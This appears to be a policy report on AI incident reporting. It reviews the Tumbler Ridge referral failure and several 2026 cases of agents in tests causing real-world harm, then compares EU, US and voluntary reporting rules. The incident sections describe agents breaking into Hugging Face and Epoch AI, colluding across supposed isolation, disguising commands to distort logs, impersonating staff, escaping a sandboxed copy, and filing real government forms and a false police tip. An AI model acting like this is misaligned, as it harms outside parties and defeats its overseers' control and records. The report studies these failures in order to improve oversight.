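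O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have changed at least some of its criteria before the shooting. If so, the company already held a closed case that it would have referred to the police under the new criteria, had someone reviewed it again. She promises to keep improving the criteria, but she doesn't promise to apply them to accounts that OpenAI has already banned. Rechecking those accounts would take little work compared with screening every new conversation, and the reviewers would start with people who had already caused concern.

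OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return also failed to find the user's second ChatGPT account. The company discovered the account only after the killer's name became public, and then told the police about it. So the police had a name that would have led OpenAI to the account, but neither had a reason to ask the other until eight people had been killed. O'Leary promises better detection of returning users and regular checks on the thresholds in the automated systems.

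Four Canadian ministers, including those for public safety and justice, met OpenAI on 24 February and told the company that no community should have to face such a tragedy. At their request, OpenAI agreed to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. It also agreed to work with the government on its referral criteria and to be more open about what it reports to the police. A direct contact should make it easier to send and explain a warning, though in June 2025 OpenAI did not warn the police about the case. The commitments in the letter also concern OpenAI's own procedures, which the company can change again.

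### The objection to a lower threshold

People tell chatbots about violent fantasies, write thrillers with them and ask about crimes in the news. A company that reports more of these conversations to the police will be monitoring its users more closely on the state's behalf, and most of the people it reports will be harmless, as in any screening for a rare danger. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If OpenAI wrongly reported one in 100,000 of 500 million users, the police would receive the names of 5,000 innocent people. Some users in distress would probably stop confiding in the chatbot, and a user planning an attack could switch to a product that nobody monitors.

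The objection is strong against referring people straight from an automated flag, but weaker against lowering the threshold for cases like this one. This account had already been through an automated filter and a human review, and staff had considered it serious enough to ban and to debate, so the relevant group is much smaller than all of ChatGPT's users. To judge a new threshold, the public would need to know how many accounts OpenAI bans over violence, how many of those it refers, and how many of the referrals prove useful. O'Leary's letter contains none of these figures, though her promise of transparency might eventually lead to some of them being published.

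### Hugging Face: the victim spoke first

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers to download.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | OpenAI launches tens of thousands of agents in a test; some begin exchanging messages that evening |
| 11 July | Agents begin a coordinated attack on Hugging Face |
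| 12 July | The attack winds down as many agents' runs end |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has been inside its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that the agent was its own |
| 29 July | Outside investigators begin work at OpenAI |
| 26 August | The investigators publish their report |

When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know which model was behind it or who was running the model, according to the software company Elcomsoft. Five days later, OpenAI identified the model and said that it had been running it in an internal test, with the model's usual refusals to help with hacking switched off. Hugging Face could see the damage, but the records of who had caused it were at OpenAI. A victim in that position can't contact the company responsible because it doesn't know which company that is, so Hugging Face made the attack public instead.

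*Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's own account, reports that monitors reading the agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but the monitors were not running during the test. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot".

In OpenAI's test, computers automatically recorded the agents' actions and reasoning, so the records contained warning signs before anyone had noticed them. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. In their written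 reasoning, they often recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their assigned task, so a monitor would not have had to rely on subtle hints.

The records were not fully reliable either. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they looked for ways to alter the record of what they had done. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, some agents made one command look like another, always on a small scale. People in child protection cases also mislead those who write the files, as Victoria Climbié's great-aunt did, but they don't usually edit the files.

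### What the outside investigators could not see

METR's staff and Greenblatt planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They returned first to clarify how OpenAI had compiled the data, and then because they had told the company that the data were incomplete. *Agent Risks and Oversight* notes that major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied fuller records. If the investigation had ended on schedule, it would have missed those findings, and perhaps nobody outside the company would have known.

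Even six days was far too short for the investigators to read some 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. They describe those agents as often unreliable. A small part of the communication about the attack was also missing from the data.

OpenAI chose the dates the work covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. It could also remove any information that was not already public, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note.

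OpenAI also excluded its own investigation and planned remedies, so the report covers the agents' actions well but doesn't establish when OpenAI's staff first suspected that their agents were responsible. OpenAI made its public statement ten days after the attack began. Some of that delay was in detection and some may have been in disclosure, but the report doesn't show how much.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after an air crash, required by law if necessary. The investigators acknowledge that they depend on good relations with AI companies and knew a harsh report might discourage companies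 from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected some judgements about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments.

The objection has merit, especially about who knew what and when. Still, the investigation corrected a mistake in the early accounts. The first public explanation was that the agents had gone looking for the answers to a test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Engineers need to know which it was to prevent a repeat, because locking away the answers would do little to stop an agent that is looking for the scoring system. Waiting for a full explanation would have meant telling Hugging Face nothing until late August. Early notices will therefore often contain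 mistakes that need correcting later.

### Anthropic: forms that looked like any others

In October 2026 it emerged that Anthropic's agents had filled in real forms on two government websites during tests. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after their practice websites failed to load. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the agents sent one application in May and 19 in August, and that officials had not processed any of them when the problem came to light.

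An AI agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police say the tip was sent on 18 July, according to *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (Wilson, 2026). Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and notified the police in October. The police made it public on 9 October. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that officials met Anthropic's representatives after learning what had happened.

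Anthropic took about ten weeks to detect the false homicide tip its AI had sent to Philadelphia police, and then less than three weeks to tell them. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, rightly treats the delay in detection as more worrying, because nobody can warn the people a false tip might mislead until someone has found it. Even if Anthropic had called the police the day it found the tip, they would have learned it was false more than two months after it was sent.

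Slow detection also allowed more forms to be submitted. The first visa application came in May, two months before the murder tip and three months before the other 19 applications. If Anthropic had noticed it at once, the company could have checked its other tests for practice websites that might fail in the same way. That might have prevented the August applications, and possibly the tip too if its cause was similar.

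The people who received the forms could not easily help, because only Anthropic could connect the forms to a test. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a filter on the Philadelphia police website had treated the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Twenty unfinished visa applications would hardly stand out at the State Department. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, but these two recipients had no reason to think the forms were evidence of anything.

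The spam filter worked well this time, but if a developer's safety team reported a dangerous user through a public web form, software might discard the report just as quietly, and the team would believe that the police had it. English professionals had the same problem when councils filed their referrals as "contacts". The direct police contacts that OpenAI promised Canada would avoid this problem, provided that someone also confirms receipt.

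The US government's response focused on disclosure. Cross reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force created on 4 October, demanded that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents, and called this "not optional". Whether or not the demand has legal force, a company could comply fully and still take ten weeks to notice an incident. Anthropic has since revised how it runs its tests, which is more likely than the demand to shorten the time taken to notice incidents, the part of the delay that mattered most.

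### Searching old records

A company can detect incidents sooner by reviewing its past logs. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests.

Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic for information on behalf of a group in the US Congress and was not satisfied with the answers. In a follow-up letter, the office asked what period and which kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that these three incidents were the only ones. It also asked which events the company had disclosed to the affected organisations or to any government body.

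The AI Incident Database's *AI evaluation organizations* page lists a further incident, in which an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a third party's system. The murder tip then came to light in late September. A search for break-ins may well miss an agent that fills in a form, because filling in a form doesn't look like an attack. A company's statement that it has reviewed its records therefore means little unless it describes what the company searched for.

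### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI: told by the next morning

News travelled much faster in an incident that the AI Incident Database dates to 20 October 2026. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety, wanted to see how agents built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon would behave when given an impossible task and told never to give up. The agents had to obtain official answers to questions that didn't exist, supposedly from a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the tester's account, describes what followed.

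About 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for passwords and test records. Epoch noticed the unusual activity before Trajectory Labs told it anything. To find out what the agents were after, its staff set up an "agent hotline" through which the agents could write to them directly. Over the next three hours the agents sent 487 messages. In some they posed as Epoch employees, and in others as engineers who needed information about the benchmark.

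Trajectory Labs told Epoch about the unauthorised attacks the next morning. Detecting the attacks and reporting them to Epoch took less than a day in total, compared with nearly three months in Philadelphia. It helped that the task named Epoch's benchmark, so the tester could work out straight away whom to tell. Epoch also studies AI and has technical staff who were paying attention to the website. A charity or a small shop might have taken far longer to notice, and even then might not have guessed that the visitors were AI agents.

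The prompt warning did not end the problem. According to 凤凰网, the two organisations agreed to use a local copy of the website for further tests. Some agents worked out that it was a copy and found their way back to the real site. The researchers blocked them, but the agents got through again by another route. The warning had been noticed, sent and apparently understood within a day, but it failed at the sixth step because the response didn't work.

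The accounts also differ about what the two organisations had agreed. The Chinese report presents the use of the copy as a joint decision, while the AI Incident Database describes the later test as "unapproved". Both could be accurate if Epoch accepted tests on a copy in general but did not approve that particular test, or did not realise that the agents could still reach the live site. In that case, the two sides left the same conversation with different ideas of what they had agreed, which is the kind of misunderstanding that Reder and Duncan described.

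The public can see the disagreement because both the tester and the affected organisation published accounts. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October and reports that the agents gained no access to private data. In the Anthropic cases, the public has had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account of what happened in its tests, because the recipients saw only the forms.

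The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its own security tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents open access to the internet and turned off some safety filters. It notified GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, before publishing the report, and contacted others whom the agents had affected. A private notice is more useful to those recipients than a public one, since it can describe exactly what to look for without also informing anyone who might copy the attack.

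### The incidents that stayed out of the news

The four cases slowed at different points.

| Case | First to notice | Delay in detecting | Delay in telling | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, first account | OpenAI | Unclear, but noticed eight months before the attack | About eight months, until after the attack | Judging it worth passing on |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face was first to announce it | Up to ten days at OpenAI | Unclear | Noticing |
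| Philadelphia tip | Anthropic | About ten weeks | Less than three weeks | Noticing |
| Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Less than a day | By the next morning | Acting |

These cases show that AI companies' reluctance to speak is not the only obstacle. In Philadelphia, most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew there was anything to report. But four cases can't show how often each step fails. These four are known because they became public, much as child protection cases are reviewed because a child died. A mass shooting will always come to light, and so will a break-in if the victim announces it. An agent's odd behaviour on a website that nobody watches may never be noticed, and a company that does notice can decide to keep quiet.

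In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, in events that closely resembled the start of the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks. If Hugging Face's staff had known about the wiki incident in July, they might at least have guessed which company's agents to ask about.

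Outside researchers found earlier activity in the public records of a web security service. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents had been using the service to get around restrictions on their internet access since at least 6 March 2026, two months before the earliest incident previously reported. The agents had also tried three times to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website. The paper links at least some of this activity to groups of agents that others had already traced to OpenAI. The researchers published it on 23 September, more than six months after the first activity they were confident about.

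Nobody knows how many more such incidents there have been. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. A systematic log would reduce selection bias, because it would include events that harmed nobody and so had no victim to report them.

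Three of the four cases also come from tests, where a company keeps detailed records and can search them afterwards. They are a poor guide to incidents where no single organisation holds the whole record, such as a hospital's AI system giving bad advice. Only Tumbler Ridge began with an ordinary user, and it has no comparison group. OpenAI has banned other people over violent conversations without telling the police, and most of them have presumably hurt nobody. Until someone counts them, the case can show that the threshold for telling the police was too high for one user, but not where it should be set for everyone else.

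## Who must report an AI incident, and to whom

Few of the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 clearly triggered a legal duty to report. The EU has had a reporting law for the most capable AI models since August 2025, and California has had one since January 2026, but both mainly cover events that kill or injure people or do very serious damage. As Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test.

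Where no rule applies, the company decides whom to tell and when. One of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After discovering the breach, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing an inbox for the general public. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A rule that names a recipient and sets a deadline could prevent both mistakes if it covers the event.

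The table compares the four main sets of rules. "Provider" is the EU's legal term for a company that develops an AI product, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | Near misses | Onward sharing | Feedback to sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems (postponed) | Provider | National authority where the incident happened | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days | No | Authority must tell the Commission | None required |
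| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice: most capable general-purpose models | Provider | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No | No specific duty | None required |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | State Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only some deception by a model | Office may inform other officials; yearly summary from 2027 | None required |
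| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California | 72 hours | Same as California | Yearly report | None required |

None of these rules requires the company to tell the victim. A developer could send California a complete report on time without telling the owner of a website damaged in the incident, unless another law, such as one on data breaches, required the developer to notify the owner.

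The deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they would not have shortened the ten weeks Anthropic took to find the false murder tip.

### Which European duties apply now

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale are safe and legal. High-risk systems include software for sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who receives welfare benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. BABL AI's *EU Commission Seeks Feedback on Draft Guidance for AI Incident Reporting* describes the aim as an early warning system and gives August 2026 as the starting date.

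An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it can have little effect until the rules defining them start.

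The postponement also affects deployers. Once the rules apply, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. Until then, a council whose software wrongly cuts off a hundred families' benefits has no such duty under the Act.

Even when Article 73 applies, it will leave out near misses. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes an incident, in which AI causes actual harm, from an "AI hazard", which is only potentially harmful. The guidance also interprets the Act as implying that a malfunction alone is not an incident, although EU rules on medical devices define incidents to include malfunctions.

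The European Commission says Article 73 is meant to detect risks early, but the article requires a report only after actual harm. If benefits software wrongly marked a thousand families as frauds and a clerk caught the error before any payment stopped, the supplier would know of a dangerous fault but would not have to report it. The rule can still give other countries early warning after the first harm, because the national authority must notify the Commission immediately.

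Article 55 imposes a separate duty, already in force, on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable models. They must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules.

A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, and can add details later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to comply with Article 55 another way.

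The Commission has also published a form for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the form makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives a company's lawyers one less reason to delay, though the facts in the report could still embarrass the company.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the very large amount of computing used to train them. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report:

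- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

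Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Of all the rules in these laws, the one on deception comes closest to covering near misses, because it can apply before anyone is hurt.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both shorten the deadline to 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta write that the laws use essentially the same definition as California and that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

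California's SB 53 also places the duty to report only on developers, although an outside evaluator may be the first to see an incident. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Under SB 53, the laboratory would have had no duty to report even if people had died.

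SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge user either, because a customer's apparent plan to commit murder does not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A developer can satisfy the 24-hour rule by telling the police, but the rule applies only to events that already meet that definition.

### The American guidance of October 2026

Three US agencies have written a definition that fits the recent incidents much better, but companies do not have to use it. The agencies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence",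 or SI, is the US government's current term for advanced AI.

The guidance defines an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

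An action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the guidance draws this line carefully. He writes that an attack on a model's safeguards and an agent that crosses a boundary on its own can produce similar headlines but are very different. He thinks Anthropic's visa applications look much like a control incident, since the agent moved from a practice website to a live government one without any hacking.

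The definition is harder to apply to the Trajectory Labs test, in which staff told the agents never to give up. Nobody seems to have told the agents to look for passwords on Epoch AI's website, but a company that wanted to avoid the label could argue that the agents were following instructions.

The agencies don't describe control incidents consistently, either. The NSA (2026) says in its press release about the guidance that these incidents have "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The guidance itself doesn't require a real-world impact, and it refers to the operator's instructions rather than the user's intent. A company relying on the press release might decide that an agent that escaped its restrictions but did no damage had not caused an incident.

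Companies that follow the guidance will do more than the laws require. They will contact affected parties, notify the government, share information publicly and set up a channel for outsiders to report problems to them. According to Hoefer, the guidance creates channels for sharing information with the three agencies about incidents and near misses, and asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs. Those logs matter because some agents in the Hugging Face attack disguised their commands.

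Each organisation still has to develop its own severity scores, because the agencies leave common ones to future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, also lists incident information sharing as future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. So the guidance covers how a company should send a warning, but officials have not decided who must deal with a danger that several organisations share.

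### The White House demand

The voluntary guidance came a week after the White House demanded disclosure on 9 October. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that Anthropic's visa applications prompted the first "action" by the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) call the demand a mandate in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. But a company can't reliably follow a mandate without knowing which events to report, where to report them and what happens if it doesn't.

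The task force has formally adopted its charter, as Gold reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the 120 days are counted from that meeting, they would end in mid-February 2027. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

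Fear of liability could make those reports less useful. A candid report may set out what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that these details could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the website of the software company Emergent. Those limits would not necessarily protect a company from private lawsuits.

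In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks to CISA, but in November 2026 the rule needed to put it into effect was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Meanwhile, CISA expanded its reporting form to cover attackers' methods in more detail. Even when the rule takes effect, CISA will receive reports from the organisations that AI agents attack, and these victims may not know whose agent it was.

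### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office. California officials said that it fell below their state's threshold.

California's position follows from the wording of SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. The damage was far below a billion dollars. Deception is the closest fit, because some agents disguised their commands and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. But the deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and disguising a few commands is weak evidence of that.

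The duty to report is less certain in Europe. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure about the attack itself. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models doesn't obviously cause any of these.

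The case for a duty to report is stronger if the definition includes serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission has said it does, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI had also signed the code of practice, which gives companies five days to report such a breach. A company that had not signed could rely on the narrower wording of the Act.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers a developer's internal tests. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before the model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). If they are right, a company might have to report an attack by a model it already sells but not the same attack by a more capable model it has yet to release. The damage to the victim would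 be the same, and the public would know less about the unreleased model.

OpenAI's notice to the AI Office doesn't settle whether it had to report, because a cautious company may report when it is unsure. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged the notice insufficient and an investigation followed. But Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission was still only planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. A recipient that asks for more when a report is unclear is doing what Laming wanted social workers to do. However, a company may also conclude that reporting early leads to an investigation that a competitor can avoid by keeping quiet.

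This was plainly a control incident under the American guidance. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they exchanged thousands of messages and broke into another company's computers without instructions. It would have been a control incident even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

### Voluntary agreements

The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement could have covered the attack too, because its categories include dangerous hacking ability and AI that acts autonomously. But Hugging Face isn't a member, so a warning sent under the agreement would have reached OpenAI's competitors but not the company under attack. Developers such as xAI and the leading Chinese companies aren't members either.

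The Forum designed the scheme to make competitors willing to talk, with legal and technical arrangements that protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and planning for incidents. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't say how many warnings were sent or give an example of an incident that a warning prevented. It wants to bring in more developers and explore sharing with governments.

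The Forum argues that reporting deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis, since a rushed report may be wrong. OpenAI's delay in Australia shows the downside of waiting for the full explanation. The European code largely avoids this conflict with a short first report and more details later.

Companies have also made promises to governments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadline, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google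 and Meta did not sign.

A signatory to the Paris Call could therefore send an alert three months late without missing a deadline. The agreement may still help if it gives officials and companies names and phone numbers.

### How much reporting takes place

Neither California nor the EU's AI Office has published a count of the incident reports it has received, and no totals are public for the American agencies' voluntary channels. California's Office of Emergency Services must issue anonymised summaries every year from 2027, and the first may show whether developers have reported anything under SB 53.

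A low number of reports would be hard to interpret. It could mean that serious incidents are rare, that companies don't notice them or don't report them, or that the definition excludes most incidents. Researchers would need to compare official reports with incidents found in other ways, as the Atlanta researchers did with police and hospital records of violence.

Public databases offer one possible comparison, but a poor one, because they cannot count incidents that a company has noticed and kept to itself. Sidhu and colleagues report that the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds cases by following the news media. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another collection, also accept submissions from the public, and the AI Incident Database has a leaderboard to encourage them. AIAAIC counts only events that become public as incidents.

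Reliance on the press also makes trends misleading. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year and journalists cover 5 per cent of them, so a database gains 50 entries. The next year, incidents fall by a fifth to 800, but reporters have become more interested and cover 10 per cent. The database gains 80 entries, 60 per cent more than the year before.

The databases are hard to combine because they use different definitions. Even within the AI Incident Database, editors use several classification schemes, some based on what caused an incident and others on the harm it did. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of these schemes to the whole collection. Someone who wanted to know how often agents escape from tests would have to read the entries and classify them again.

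The best international comparison so far is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information available by 31 August. It covers whether countries have reporting arrangements, not how many reports they receive. Fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most countries did better at setting up institutions, so a country may well have an AI safety body that receives few incident reports.

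The organisers warn against treating the results as a ranking. Public information may miss confidential channels between companies and governments, and the cut-off date came before the American guidance and the Paris Call. Neither of those obliges a company to report, however, so counting them as stable arrangements would be generous.

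## Which lessons apply to AI incident reporting

Most countries do not yet have stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, so they can still learn from other fields before writing their rules. The failures in child and public protection suggest nine arrangements worth copying. Nobody has tested any of them on AI incidents, and several are better suited to reporting faults in AI systems than to reporting dangerous users.

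| Lesson | Arrangement for AI | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Give each risk a named owner | One person stays responsible until someone else accepts the case in writing | Strong that having no owner is dangerous, weaker that naming one is enough |
| Provide a recipient for lesser concerns | A contact point takes any concern and forwards it | Strong for faults, tentative for users |
| Share at a lower threshold than you act | Companies pass on near misses, and only some lead to an investigation | Strong for faults, weak for users |
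| State what a report is for | The sender marks each report "for action" or "for information" | Moderate, but the change costs almost nothing |
| Tell the sender what happened | The recipient replies, naming whoever is investigating | Moderate |
| Use common identifiers | Numbers for the model version, the agent and the incident | Strong, mostly on evidence from AI |
| Keep a running chronology | One dated list of events for each risk | Moderate |
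| Let staff challenge a decision not to report | A protected route to an outside body | Moderate |
| Pool anonymous near misses | A shared database without names | Moderate, with good results from one city |

### Owners and recipients

The Southport case shows the danger of leaving no one responsible for a risk, and bystander experiments suggest one reason this happens. Neither kind of evidence depends on anything specific to children, so the lesson should also apply to a fault that a developer, a software supplier and a bank all know about.

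The Fishmongers' Hall attack showed that naming an owner for a risk isn't enough. The owner also needs access to the evidence. Schnurr points out that Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to investigate a serious incident but does not require the provider's suppliers to cooperate. A company that builds a product on another company's model could therefore be responsible for the risk but unable to see the relevant records, unless its contract gives it access.

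People with less serious concerns also need somewhere to report them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. One of its examples is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each to the right agency, so callers don't have to know which agency that is. The paper also cites a European poll in which 81 per cent of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, and only 10 per cent told a government agency. People will probably take most concerns about AI to the deployer first too, so the deployer needs to know where to send them.

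A contact point for reporting faults would be cheap and hard to object to. One for reporting dangerous users would be riskier. It would need police officers who could discuss a case without automatically sending someone to the user's home, and the main evidence that it would help is a single case, Tumbler Ridge.

### Thresholds and replies

Several signs that are each too weak to justify an investigation can together point to a serious risk. Near misses are the obvious example in AI. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. A reporting rule that covered only major harm would have missed more than 99 per cent of these incidents.

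A false alarm about a user can send the police to an innocent person's home, while one about a fault just takes up some of an engineer's time. Mandatory reporting in Western Australia produced many more reports for each confirmed case. A developer could reduce the harm to users by asking the police for advice without naming the user. But in the Tumbler Ridge case, the police could have connected the user with the guns they had once seized only if OpenAI had given them a name. This conflict between protecting users' privacy and letting the police match records has no simple solution, and it is the main reason to keep the threshold for reporting users higher than the one for reporting faults.

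Marking an AI incident report "for action" or "for information" would address the kind of confusion English councils had between referrals and contacts. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that distinguishes initial, follow-up and final reports, and it could include a tick box for what the sender wants. Such a small addition needs little evidence to justify it, but senders may learn to tick "for action" every time, which would make the box uninformative.

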